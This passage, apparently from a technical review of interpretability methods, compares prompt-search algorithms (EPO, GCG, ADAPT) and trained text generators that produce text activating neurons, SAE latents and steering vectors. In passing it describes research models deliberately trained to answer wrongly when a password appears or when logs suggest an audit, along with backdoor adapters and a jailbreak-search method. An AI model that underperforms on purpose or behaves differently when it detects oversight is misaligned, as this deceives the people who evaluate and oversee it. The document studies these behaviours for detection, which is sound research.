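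Replacing one token at a time gives better evidence about which parts of a prompt matter. For a few other neurons, the researchers tried 32 replacements for each token and recorded how far the activation fell. If even the best replacement caused a large drop, the neuron depended on that exact token. A layer 2 neuron depended mainly on tokens near the end of its prompt, while a layer 17 neuron also depended on earlier context.

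The findings on L10.N5 come from 60 runs with different random starting prompts. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. The neuron responds mainly to example phrases only when its activation is above about 5, so someone who ran EPO once could have seen no sign of the pattern. At about 200 seconds per run, all 60 would take more than three hours on one GPU.

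EPO found prompts that were not gibberish (cross-entropy of about 4) and activated L10.N5 by 1 to 1.5 more than the best examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

### Random directions in the residual stream

To test EPO on arbitrary vectors, Thompson and colleagues drew 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B. For each prompt, they normalised the residual stream by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then took the dot product with the direction. Some directions are easier to match than others, so they also scored 1,024 prompts of random tokens and reported each result as the number of standard deviations above the random prompts' average.

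EPO's best prompts matched the directions more closely than the best passages in 100 million tokens of the Pile. This advantage depended on garbled text. The best matches among EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 were broadly similar in strength to those from the Pile, but slightly weaker. The researchers did not apply this limit to the Pile, which may have favoured it slightly, since some of its passages also exceed 6. To make EPO's prompts about as fluent as the Pile, they had to accept matches up to three standard deviations below the best.

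These results suggest that EPO can find readable matches for a steering vector about as well as a fairly large scan, using only the vector. However, they come from one older model, and EPO's matches were considerably weaker in the middle layers. That could be a drawback for steering vectors, since steering worked best in those layers in the experiments on relationship-seeking Llama models.

The directions in this test were random, so a strong match does not show that a vector represents a concept. As with dataset search, a few random directions from the same layer make a useful control.

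The weight $\lambda$ on the fluency penalty also needs adjusting for a steering vector. Thompson and colleagues chose their values of $\lambda$ for activations of roughly the same size as the cross-entropy. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so at $\lambda = 1$, raising it from 0 to 1 would offset a cross-entropy increase of only 1. A raw dot product might be in the hundreds, and then even $\lambda = 10$ could have little effect. The search could also raise a raw dot product just by increasing the activation's norm.

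Even a readable prompt may not name the concept. In another experiment, the researchers searched for prompts that make Pythia-12B predict a chosen next word. They banned the word itself from the prompts, because otherwise the search often repeated it. For "grand", one prompt was "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", presumably because "grand opening" would fit next. Someone who did not know the target would have to guess it from what could follow. Prompts for a steering vector may be hard to interpret for the same reason if the vector, like the reputation latent described earlier, represents what the model is about to write.

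### Why the strongest input may not be typical

Optimisation finds the prompts that activate a direction most strongly, which can differ from those that activate it in ordinary use. Suppose a steering vector is the sum of two orthogonal directions of length 1, one for formal language and one for legal topics. Formal text about cookery might have a dot product of 1 with the vector, as might casual text about the law, while formal legal text would reach 2. The search would favour formal legal prompts, and a reader could conclude that the vector represents legal documents, although it also matches text with only one of the two properties.

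Olah and colleagues describe a similar error with images. The optimised image for one neuron showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron responds to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images at once, penalising similarity between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but fur-like texture remained. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed that the neuron responds to this texture. They included a spoon whose surface resembled dog fur.

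Polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, are harder to interpret by optimising an input. In one image model, a neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. An image optimised to activate it shows whichever of these the search reaches, or a blend of them. Language models have similar neurons. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) optimised inputs to BERT on a larger scale and found that individual neurons do not represent clear-cut units such as words.

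L10.N5 is also polysemantic, since many unrelated prompts give it activations of up to 5. EPO cannot show how often the neuron activates above that level in normal use, because the prompts it optimises are not a sample of real text. A dataset search could show this by measuring how much of the neuron's activity on ordinary text comes from example phrases.

Another Pythia neuron, L3.N1000, had no clear meaning, even though EPO again found prompts that activated it more strongly than the dataset maximum of 4.6. The strongest prompts contained words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem", list numbers such as "1:", and the word "depending".

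The penalty that separates similar images could in principle work for text, but EPO does not use it. EPO gets some variety from different random starting prompts, which often lead to quite different results. Forcing prompts apart could also add irrelevant details, since Olah and colleagues found that the penalty sometimes added them to images, such as eyes.

Choosing a better target may help more. Researchers train sparse autoencoders partly to make each latent respond to a single concept, which would give a search fewer unrelated meanings to mix together. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature* applies EPO to selected latents in GPT-2 Small and a Gemma model, and the resulting prompts mostly resembled the text suggested by the dataset examples. For GPT-2, some prompts activated latents more strongly than any dataset example, though the dataset contained only about 3 million tokens.

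## Why prompt search gets stuck, and how ADAPT responds

A search that changes one token at a time gets stuck when no single change raises the activation, even if changing two tokens together would. Researchers call this a local minimum because they usually write the objective as a loss to minimize. Cardoso and colleagues studied how GCG gets stuck when it targets SAE latents, and designed an algorithm, ADAPT, to make this less likely.

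A password task in *ContextBench*, a benchmark for methods that rewrite text to activate a chosen latent or change a model's behaviour, illustrates the problem. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password, then used EPO and GCG to look for prompts that made wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered the password "flower" in 5.1 per cent of cases and GCG in 2.5 per cent, but neither ever recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". If a model reacts only to the whole phrase, adding one of its words to the prompt doesn't improve the score, so the search doesn't favour prompts that keep that word.

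### Where GCG goes wrong

Some SAE latents respond to a single token. The Gemma 2 models used in these experiments have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so Cardoso and colleagues compare finding the right one to looking for a needle in a haystack. Latents are also not at right angles to one another, so a prompt can activate the target slightly because it matches a different latent, and the search may keep improving that match.

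GCG relies on the gradient to narrow the search. To test how well this works, Cardoso and colleagues revisited GCG's best and worst attempts on each of 50 latents. They generated 64 new swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates, and another 64 from tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that position. Then they recorded which swaps raised the activation.

Among the first 64 tokens, those near the top of the gradient ranking raised the activation only slightly more often than those near the bottom, although they produced more of the large gains. Many of the useful swaps in the second set had poor gradient estimates. The lowest-ranked tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting, whose effect the gradient seems to underestimate.

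The gradient still helps to shorten the list of candidate tokens, but it does little to order the tokens on that list and leaves out some good ones. The 1,024 tokens on the shortlist are only 0.4 per cent of the vocabulary, and when the researchers drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, those the gradient ranked higher produced more improvements.

GCG's results also depend heavily on luck. In another experiment, Cardoso and colleagues chose 50 mostly difficult latents from the last three layers they studied. They ran GCG three times from a prompt the model had written and three times from a string of random tokens. Final activations from the same starting prompt typically differed by 20 per cent of the highest activation in the dataset, because GCG picks its candidate swaps at random.

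The starting prompt mattered too. The model-written one did better in 62 per cent of comparisons. However, the researchers picked these two prompts because they were the best and worst of six in an earlier test. With only one prompt of each kind, the result doesn't show that model-written prompts are generally better.

### Beam search and its limits

BEAST instead builds prompts from scratch, without gradients. Sadasivan and colleagues designed it in 2024 to attack safety-trained models. It keeps a set of unfinished prompts, called a beam. In each round it extends every prompt in several ways, each adding one token to which the model assigns high probability, then scores the results and keeps the best. In the version Cardoso and colleagues tested, the beam held 128 prompts with 32 extensions each, so every round produced 4,096 candidates.

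BEAST is fast because the forward pass that scores a prompt also gives the model's predictions for the next token. But BEAST only adds tokens at the end, so it can't correct an early choice that turns out badly.

### How ADAPT works

ADAPT begins with a beam search and then improves the results by swapping tokens. It runs three beams, starting from 5,000 single tokens in the published experiments. Each beam forms a group, and the groups stay separate so that the search doesn't settle early on small variations of one prompt.

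The beam search inserts tokens in the middle of prompts as well as adding them at the end. This matters because ADAPT scores a prompt by the latent's activation on its last token. Suppose a latent fires only on "magnet". If the search could only add tokens at the end, it would have to keep adding "magnet" to keep the score from dropping. Because it can insert tokens earlier, it can leave "magnet" at the end and look for a context that makes the latent fire more strongly.

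The second stage lasts 25 rounds and works towards prompts of ten tokens. In each round, ADAPT randomly chooses either the gradient-guided swap from GCG or a swap that replaces a token with one sampled from the model's own predictions at that position. Sampling can find useful tokens that the gradient ranks too low. It also needs no backward pass, so ADAPT uses the saved compute to work on 20 prompts in those rounds instead of 10.

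ADAPT then decides which prompts to keep. It always keeps the two best prompts from each group, so no group dies out. The remaining places go to the candidates that most improve on their own group's previous best. For example, a candidate that raises one group's best activation from 10 to 15 has priority over one that raises another's from 40 to 42. No group can take more than twice its proportional share of these remaining places.

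The last component is a fluency penalty that starts near zero and grows during the search. Its weight in round $t$ is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + \exp(-s\,(t - t_{\mathrm{mid}}))}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest weight (3 in the experiments), $t_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the round in which the weight rises fastest, and $s$ sets how sudden the rise is. With $s = 0.5$ and $t_{\mathrm{mid}} = 15$, for instance, the weight would be 0.02 in round 5, 1.5 in round 15 and 2.98 in round 25. ADAPT multiplies this weight by the amount by which the prompt's cross-entropy exceeds a chosen threshold, and subtracts the result from the activation. Prompts below the threshold pay nothing. The search can therefore pass through garbled text early on, when it is still looking for the pattern that activates the latent.

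### The test on Gemma latents

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and BEAST on 486 SAE latents, 81 from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They chose latents that differed in how often they fire, how concentrated their activation is on one token, and how many different tokens activate them.

Activations vary widely between latents, so the researchers compared each optimised prompt with dataset examples from Neuronpedia. The activation ratio is the prompt's activation divided by that of the strongest dataset example. A prompt that reaches 30 when the strongest example reaches 25 has a ratio of 1.2. The activation rank is where the prompt would place among the 15 strongest examples, from 1 if it beats them all to 16 if it beats none.

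ADAPT found a more strongly activating prompt than GCG for 70.4 per cent of latents, than EPO for 78.6 per cent and than BEAST for 84.0 per cent. Its average activation ratio matched or exceeded every other method's in all six layers. Of the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. GCG and BEAST often failed on different latents, which may be why ADAPT, which combines beam search with gradient-guided swaps, does well in all the layers.

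The comparison put EPO at a disadvantage in two ways. EPO ran for 50 rounds, whereas in the Pythia experiments it ran for 300 with regular restarts. EPO also selects from one shared population, so its six prompts tend to become variations of one another. GCG's six prompts developed independently, and only the best one counted. The researchers acknowledge the second difference. They didn't remove ADAPT's components one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

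### The dispute over fluency

EPO's designers wanted readable prompts because optimised gibberish is hard to interpret. *ContextBench* also aims for fluency because a deployed model is more likely to encounter fluent text, and because such text may reveal patterns that hold for other inputs. The benchmark therefore considers only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human writing. Values below 3 often come from repeating the same word.

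*ContextBench* also introduces two extensions of EPO that can change several tokens at once, which helps with local minima as well as fluency. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o writes variations of the current prompts every 50 rounds, and these join the search. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of tokens with the highest activation and a random selection of the others. A second model, LLaDA, then fills the gaps using the text on both sides.

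On 102 Gemma latents, EPO and both extensions found fluent prompts that beat the dataset examples at least about 95 per cent of the time. EPO-Inpainting beat ordinary EPO on 60 per cent of latents (95 per cent confidence interval 50.5 to 69.6 per cent). EPO-Assist beat ordinary EPO on 57 per cent, but its advantage is uncertain because the interval (47.4 to 66.3 per cent) includes 50 per cent. GPT-4o did much worse without a search. Although it was given the dataset examples and a description of the latent, the dataset examples beat its prompts on 81.3 per cent of latents.

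Some of the prompts revealed errors or omissions in existing interpretations. The dataset examples for one latent suggested that it responds mainly to recent celebrities, but optimised prompts naming famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another latent responded mostly to the number "1", which its published description omitted.

EPO beat GCG easily in this benchmark, whereas it lost to GCG in the ADAPT experiments. A third comparison, by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, used 64 activations from web text as targets and found little difference. The three tests gave the algorithms different numbers of prompts to work with:

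| Test | Prompts per GCG run | Prompts per EPO run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardoso and colleagues, 486 latents | 6, independent | 6, shared population | GCG higher on 63.2% of latents |
| *ContextBench*, 102 latents | 1 | 8 | EPO higher on 92.4% of latents, counting only fluent prompts |
| De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 64 activations | 1 | 3 | Average cosine 0.390 for GCG, 0.396 for EPO |

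In the third test, the two algorithms tried almost the same number of candidates in total. EPO's prompts had an average cross-entropy of 4.91, while GCG's averaged 13.22, about as high as that of random tokens. With small penalties, EPO produced much more fluent text without losing much activation, although it took more than three times as long.

Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency is worth pursuing for its own sake. They first added a fluency penalty to GCG at four strengths to test whether it helps the search avoid local minima. Stronger penalties led to lower activations, so the penalty didn't help. However, it applied from the first round, unlike ADAPT's.

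Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, then judged prompts for 60 latents to test whether a penalty makes prompts easier to interpret. For each latent, they saw an explanation of what it detects, its top dataset examples, and three prompts in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with a penalty of weight 1, and one from ADAPT. They scored each prompt from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples).

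The penalty made no significant difference to GCG's scores, while ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's. Stronger activation went with better scores, with a correlation of 0.645 for GCG's prompts. Nearly all the GCG prompts that beat the best dataset example were interpretable. The researchers conclude that a search should aim for high activation first, and that the interpretable pattern will usually come with it.

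This is good evidence against adding a fixed penalty to GCG, but it doesn't rule out other uses of fluency. The study included only one penalty weight. ADAPT's prompts came from a search that added a fluency penalty late and sampled many tokens from the model's predictions, and the raters saw no version of ADAPT without these features. The raters also knew what each latent was supposed to detect, so they were judging whether they could recognise a known pattern, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. A prompt scored lower on the scale if it showed the pattern in a different language from the dataset examples, though such a prompt might teach a researcher something new.

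*ContextBench* includes a human study in which five people rated the fluency of 80 passages. Their average ratings agreed closely with cross-entropy (rank correlation 0.94). This supports using cross-entropy to measure fluency, but it doesn't show whether fluent prompts explain a latent better.

In an example from De Schamphelaere and colleagues, a fairly readable prompt still misses the meaning. The target activation was taken at the word "contained" in a news report about how milk varies between mothers. EPO's best match included the phrase "a transition zone containing both Tropical species". It matched the verb but had nothing about milk or mothers, and the cosine was only 0.32. Someone using prompt search on an unknown vector would do well to check how strong the match is before reading much into the words.

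### When an optimised input misleads

Even a strong match can be misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that images optimised for feature visualisation may have little to do with how an image model processes ordinary photographs.

The researchers first built a model in which the image optimised for a unit was unrelated to what the unit responded to in photographs. In one example, they added a small circuit to an image classifier so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs, but optimising an image for it produced a picture of a doughnut. The circuit detected whether an input was a photograph or an optimised image and switched the unit's response accordingly. They could give every unit in the last layer a false picture this way, while the model's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

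Someone would have to build such a circuit on purpose, so the researchers also tested an ordinary classifier. If an optimised image of a cat shows what the model responds to in cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Through about the first two-thirds of the network, the image's activations were no more similar to those from cat photographs than to those from photographs of other things. The similarity to cat photographs rose only in the later layers.

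Geirhos and colleagues also proved that this kind of problem can't be ruled out in general. Even if we know which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, we can't be sure whether a new input will fall nearer the top or the bottom of the range. This is because, for almost any kind of function, including neural networks, many different functions share these extremes and disagree everywhere else. The proof covers the worst case and doesn't show that real units usually behave so unpredictably. It applies to steering vectors because the network that turns text into the residual stream isn't simple, even though the dot product with the residual stream is.

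Cardoso and colleagues list causal grounding as an advantage of optimised prompts, since the prompt itself makes the latent fire, whatever chance associations a corpus contains. That is true of that prompt, but the latent may still fire for other reasons in ordinary text. Their rating study partly addresses this concern, because GCG's most activating prompts usually showed the same pattern as the dataset examples. It can't resolve the concern for a vector that has no dataset examples to compare with.

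The check on the ordinary classifier would also work for text. A researcher could compare an optimised prompt's activations in earlier layers with those of a few natural sentences that seem to express the same concept. If the prompt resembles those sentences no more than unrelated ones, it probably activates the vector through a different mechanism. Readable prompts seem more likely to pass this test, which may be the best argument for fluency, but neither the ADAPT paper nor *ContextBench* reports such a test.

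Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest ideas rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples. To test an idea about a steering vector, a researcher could write new sentences with and without the suspected concept and see whether the concept raises the match with the vector. This needs only a few forward passes, and the sentences don't depend on the search that suggested the idea.

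### From latents to steering vectors

Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT only on SAE latents in the residual stream of one model, apart from a brief experiment with pairs of latents. They suggest applying it to steering vectors and circuit components in the future. De Schamphelaere and colleagues didn't include ADAPT in their comparison, so its results can't be compared directly with theirs.

Some causes of failure may matter less for steering vectors. If a latent fires on only one token, the search gets little signal until it finds that token, whereas nearly every text has some cosine similarity with a steering vector, and small improvements are usually possible. However, a steering vector often mixes several meanings, while a latent should ideally have one. Separate groups could help if they converge on different parts of the mixture, but a single score for the whole vector does not specifically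 reward this.

ADAPT would also need its penalty weight adjusted to the scale of the new score, as EPO would. The activation ratio requires a dataset search for the best example, which prompt search is meant to avoid. Random directions from the same layer could provide a comparison instead.

The closest evidence comes from another *ContextBench* task, which uses a model trained to give wrong answers whenever a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. When EPO optimised prompts to make wrong answers more likely, it never found any that resembled these logs. The researchers then trained linear probes to detect the logs from the model's activations, and used EPO to optimise prompts to match a probe's direction. These prompts were much closer to the real logs and made the model give wrong answers nearly every time. Prompt search can therefore work well on a direction that isn't an SAE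 latent, at least when the direction was trained to detect something in the input. A steering vector built for its effect on the output may be a harder target.

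## Language models trained to write activating text

Prompt search starts again from random tokens for every vector and reuses nothing from earlier runs. Researchers can instead train a language model once to turn vectors into text that activates them. Sampling texts for a new vector then takes only a few seconds. This is amortisation, which means doing a large computation once so that each later use needs little computation.

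### Recovering the text behind an activation

The first models of this kind, activation inverters, are given an activation from a separate subject model and trained to reproduce the text it came from. Training data are easy to collect because a researcher only needs to run text through the subject model and save the activations alongside the text.

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, begin with a definition of what an activation encodes. If many different texts produce nearly the same activation, it can only tell the rest of the model what those texts have in common. They call this set of texts the preimage:

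$$B_\epsilon(z) = \{\, x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $z$ is the activation to interpret, $f(x)$ is the activation that text $x$ produces at the same place in the model, $D$ is a measure of distance, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. The threshold has to be above zero because different texts rarely produce exactly the same activation. The researchers adjusted it until the texts within that distance shared a coherent concept, so its value depends partly on their judgement.

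There are too many possible texts to test them all, so a trained decoder generates candidates. Because the decoder has learned to reproduce one exact text, its samples tend to vary too little. Huang and colleagues therefore add noise to the activation and sample less predictable tokens. They then run each sample through the subject model and measure how far the resulting activation is from $z$ to check whether the text belongs to the preimage. This check doesn't show whether the samples represent the whole preimage. If the decoder never generates some kind of text in the preimage, a reader will think the activation is more specific than it is.

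Huang and colleagues applied the method to a small transformer trained to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", the model should output 8, the number of times "v" appears before the bar. They examined an input with three "g"s. Before the first layer's MLP, the closest samples all had "g" as the letter to count, but some contained three and others four. After the MLP, only samples with three remained within the threshold. One layer later, at the colon, the count was still three but the letter varied, so the model had kept the count and mostly dropped the letter. The researchers confirmed this route by replacing activations along it with those from an input with a different count.

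*InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) also interprets an activation through the range of inputs that produce similar activations, but in large language models. It doesn't assume that concepts correspond to directions or that only a few are active at once, so it could be useful for parts of a circuit that don't fit the linear representation hypothesis.

*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a Wikipedia passage can be recovered from the activation at its last token. It trained a small network, called an adapter, to convert the activation into token embeddings for a second language model's prompt, and the second model then wrote out the passage. With 16-token passages, the second model recovered about half of the words. For Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones, where 1 is perfect, but the general topic was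 preserved much better. Middle layers gave the best results in that model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) also found that the choice of layer affects how much text a model can reconstruct from activations.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the second model was just guessing typical Wikipedia text by pairing activations with unrelated passages, and performance collapsed. But the model did make up some details. One passage introduced 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards, and the reconstruction had 14 films submitted to the 80th. Without the original, a reader could not have known which details were wrong. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) adds a round of training on preferences between outputs to try to reduce such inventions.

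These inverters all learn from activations that text produced. A steering vector is usually a difference between average activations or the result of training, so there may be no text for an inverter to recover.

### Training on the match itself

De Schamphelaere and colleagues designed a generator called a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM), which accepts any direction in the residual stream. They use "metamodel" to mean a model that interprets another model. The MAEM is meant to write whatever text best matches the direction, even if the direction came from a different text or from no text at all.

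The MAEM starts as a copy of the subject model, Qwen3.6-27B, and reads directions from layer 42. Its prompt contains a placeholder token. After the second layer, the program adds the direction $v$ to the residual stream $r$ at that token:

$$r' = r + \|r\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The added vector always has the same length as the residual stream it is added to, so steering vectors of length 3 and 300 give the same result if they point the same way. The sign still matters, so $v$ and $-v$ are different inputs. Because the vector comes from layer 42 but is added at an early layer, the generator has to learn what its direction means there. Before training, the same injection produced texts with an average cosine similarity of 0.191 to their targets, barely above the 0.175 for texts generated from a different prompt without a vector.

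To score a text $x$, the researchers run it through the original subject model, with nothing injected, and take the highest cosine on any token:

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos(v, h_t(x))$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the layer-42 activation at token $t$.

Training has two stages. In the first, the generator learns to write a given text for each direction, using 8 million examples. Half of the examples pair an activation from web text with the short passage that produced it. The other half pair encoder and decoder directions from an SAE with about 2 million latents with passages that strongly activate them. Finding those passages required searching about a billion tokens, but the search is needed only once per subject model.

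The second stage uses reinforcement learning, so it needs only directions, not example texts. For each direction, the generator writes eight texts and the subject model scores them. Training then makes the generator more likely to write texts that score above the average of the eight and less likely to write texts that score below it. Only the last 16 tokens of each text count toward the score, and a small length penalty lowers the score of a 64-token text by 0.014.

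The texts stayed readable even though this score doesn't reward fluency. Gemma-4-31B, a model from another family, assigned them slightly higher probability than the passages that produced the target activations. Claude Sonnet 5 judged them at least as coherent as those passages in 67 per cent of comparisons. Starting from a language model probably helps, because most of what it writes is already fluent, whereas GCG can choose any string of tokens. De Schamphelaere and colleagues haven't tested how much longer training could continue before the text deteriorates.

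The second stage took 300 updates of 16,384 texts each, or 4.9 million texts. At the sampling speed the researchers measured on an H200, writing them would take about 70 hours, as long as roughly 900 GCG runs, not counting the training. That is far too much compute for someone with a handful of vectors, unless a suitable generator already exists. The researchers have released theirs, but it works only for Qwen3.6-27B, and they haven't shown that the method transfers to other models. They also didn't compare the two training stages at equal compute, so it's unclear how much the second one contributes.

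### How closely the texts match

The main test used 486 activations from web documents that the generator had not seen in training. As in the dataset search described earlier, the researchers subtracted the average activation before computing each cosine. GCG and EPO take much longer per target, so the researchers ran them on only 64 of the activations.

| Method | Average cosine, 486 activations | Average cosine, subset of 64 |
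|---|---|---|
| MAEM, one text | 0.759 | 0.746 |
| MAEM, best of 8 texts | 0.822 | 0.812 |
| MAEM, best of 64 texts | 0.850 | – |
| Best passage in 10 million tokens | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| EPO | – | 0.396 |
| GCG | – | 0.390 |

A single MAEM text beat the best corpus passage for 92 per cent of the targets, and the best of eight beat it for 97 per cent. If dataset search kept improving at the rate measured up to 10 million tokens, it would need about 1.7 billion tokens to equal one MAEM text on average. The search corpus came from the generator's training documents, so the generator didn't benefit from a different kind of web text, though it did benefit indirectly from the billion-token search for SAE passages.

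One of the targets is the news report about mothers' milk, on which EPO matched little more than the verb "contained". The best corpus passage had a cosine of 0.47, while the MAEM's best text reached 0.88. That text ended with "different mothers' guts contained different bacteria". It captured the variation between mothers and the scientific setting, but replaced the milk with gut bacteria.

The generator can't produce a close match for every vector. On 512 random directions, its texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.049. This gives a baseline for steering vectors, since a score near that would mean the text hardly matches the vector.

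### Why prompt search does badly on this test

Prompt search often outperformed dataset examples when the target was a neuron or an SAE latent. Here the target is an activation with thousands of nonzero entries, and cosine similarity compares all of them at once.

As the example with two-entry vectors showed, a text can have a higher dot product with a vector than another text does, but a lower cosine. A garbled prompt can strongly activate a neuron regardless of what else it adds to the residual stream, but when the score is cosine, anything it adds that is unrelated to the vector lowers the score.

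An activation from a real document reflects the current word, its grammatical role, the topic and some of the earlier text. A prompt has to get many of these right to produce a closely matching activation. This is difficult when changing one token at a time, because a new topic may require several new words before the score improves. The MAEM instead writes whole phrases and has learned which kinds of phrase produce which activations.

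The choice of target seems to matter more than the use of cosine. In Thompson and colleagues' test on random directions, normalising the residual stream made the dot product nearly equivalent to a cosine, and EPO's best prompts still beat the corpus. De Schamphelaere and colleagues mention an earlier run on SAE latents in which GCG reached higher cosines than a previous version of the MAEM. Random directions and latents aren't tied to one particular position in a document, so a prompt has fewer details to reproduce.

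Most steering vectors probably fall between these cases. Averaging over many texts removes much of what is specific to any one of them, but can leave a mixture of topic, style and format. The MAEM's large advantage over prompt search on document activations may therefore be smaller on steering vectors.

The set-up also put prompt search at some disadvantage. GCG and EPO optimised the cosine without subtracting the average activation, and the researchers subtracted it only when scoring the results. The MAEM's training reward also left out this subtraction. Each search ran once per target, from one random start, although the best result in a run had varied widely between starts in the Pythia experiments.

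### Other languages, code and mathematics

The generator was trained only on English web text and on directions from an SAE trained on such text. To see how far it generalises, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested it on 21 other sources: eight programming languages, four kinds of mathematical text, and nine collections of text in eight natural languages. For each source, they compared the best of eight MAEM texts with the best passage from up to 10 million tokens of that source.

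The MAEM did better on 12 sources and worse on seven (Hindi, Thai, Go, Haskell, SQL, Lean and Isabelle). The results for Greek and for shell scripts were unclear. None of the gains was as large as the one for English. Lean and Isabelle are languages for writing formal proofs, and code in them is very repetitive. For about a third of their targets, the corpus contained an exact copy of the text leading up to the target, which makes dataset search much easier. Copies were rare in Hindi and Thai, so they don't explain those losses.

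When the search used only the English corpus, the MAEM outperformed the search on all 21 sources by at least 0.219. This is the more relevant comparison for someone who doesn't know what kind of text a vector responds to, since someone who suspects that it responds to Haskell, for example, can search Haskell code.

Generated texts that closely matched a target were not always in the right language. A language classifier labelled only 36 per cent of the best generated texts for Greek targets as Greek, compared with 84 per cent of the best corpus passages. The classifier may have struggled with short texts, but at least some of the mismatches were real. For one Czech passage about computer terminals, the best generated text was mostly in Polish and still reached a cosine of 0.83. For a block of Python code, the generator wrote a numbered list in English on a similar subject, with no sign that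 the target came from code.

### Which latents the generator fails to activate

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also gave the generator the encoder directions of 512 latents from an SAE not used in its training. For 11 per cent of the latents, the best of eight generated texts was not expected to make the latent fire. For 6.5 per cent, none of 64 texts made it fire.

The best of eight texts beat the strongest passage in 10 million tokens 31 per cent of the time, and the best of 64 did so 46 per cent. EPO beat the dataset examples far more often in *ContextBench*, though with a different model, latents and dataset. Prompt search may therefore still be better for activating one latent as strongly as possible.

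Most of the failures involved rare latents. The best of eight texts activated 62 per cent of latents in the rarest quarter and at least 97 per cent in each of the other three. The generator did worse on held-out latents from the larger SAE that had supplied its training directions, activating only 79 per cent of even the most common quarter.

What the latent responds to also mattered. The researchers sorted nearly 2,000 latents by the text that activates them, and counted how often all eight generated texts failed:

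| What the latent responds to | Share never fired by eight texts |
|---|---|
| A place in a repeated template | 38% |
| A copy of earlier text | 34% |
| Numbers | 27% |
| A place in a list or table | 25% |
| Names of people, places and the like | 14% |
| A particular word | 4.5% |
| A topic | 1.6% |

This is a drawback for research on induction and similar circuits, because the generated texts may capture the topic of a passage but miss the repetition that makes a component respond.

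The latents that failed had fired a median of 2,760 times in a 60.8-million-token corpus, so a lack of suitable text isn't the problem. When the researchers showed another language model 16 passages that activate a latent, the best of its eight texts fired the latent 95 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the MAEM. The direction alone may not contain enough information about the context in which the latent fires, in which case other methods that use only the direction would struggle with the same latents. The researchers offer this as an untested conjecture.

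More training on the difficult latents didn't help. In one attempt, the generator learned to fire 26 latents it had previously missed but lost the ability to fire 304 others.

### Why more samples may add little

Writing several texts for one direction is useful only if they show different aspects of it. The Vendi score measures this variety by estimating how many distinct texts a set amounts to. For eight texts, it ranges from 1 if they all have the same meaning to 8 if they have nothing in common. Eight MAEM texts for a latent scored 2.2, compared with 2.9 for its top eight corpus passages. The MAEM texts are probably less varied because the reward scores each text separately and doesn't take variety into account.

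Low diversity in the texts makes descriptions too narrow. When a language model described a latent from 16 MAEM texts, its description matched 38 per cent of other passages that activate the latent, compared with 71 per cent when it used 16 corpus passages. The MAEM-based descriptions correctly excluded 99 per cent of passages that don't activate the latent, compared with 91 per cent for the corpus-based ones. All the test passages came from a corpus, which favours the corpus-based descriptions.

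The researchers chose one latent to illustrate the problem. Its strongest MAEM texts all said that an analysis had identified or uncovered many things, mostly known compounds, and its description repeated that wording. But corpus passages showed that the latent responds more generally to reports of scientific findings, including words such as "found" and "revealed".

Choosing the 16 most varied texts out of 64 hardly improved the descriptions. Raising the sampling temperature and adding noise to the vector, as Huang and colleagues did, might produce texts that are more varied but match the vector less well. Someone with only one vector can also write variations of the MAEM's texts by hand.

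### What checking a text can and can't prove

Anyone with the subject model can run a generated text through it and measure the cosine between the resulting activation and the vector. No human or language model has to judge the result, so the generator can't improve its score by making a plausible claim.

The measurement doesn't show which parts of the text matter. In the milk example, the four best texts all mentioned gut bacteria and scored 0.87 or 0.88. A reader who had only these texts would probably conclude that the activation was about the gut. Replacing "guts" with "milk" and measuring the cosine again would test that conclusion and take almost no compute.

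The token with the highest score can also be far from the informative word. In another experiment, the target was the activation at the end of a question that asked about the capital of the largest island nation without naming the country. Seven of eight MAEM texts included "Indonesia", the correct country. But the cosine at "Indonesia" was close to zero, and the highest values, between 0.36 and 0.42, came at the final word "at". Another method produced some texts with Australia or New Zealand instead, and these scored about as high, so the cosine didn't distinguish the right country from the wrong ones.

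A low score doesn't prove that a text is wrong, either. For the write directions of the backdoor adapters described earlier, many of the generator's texts contained the planted words, although their cosines were no higher than those of the best corpus passages for random directions. The generator's texts can apparently reflect what a direction stands for without matching it closely. The same could happen with steering vectors trained for their effects, so it makes sense to read the texts even when the scores are low, and to treat any shared theme as a guess that needs testing by other means.

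## Reading a direction as output tokens

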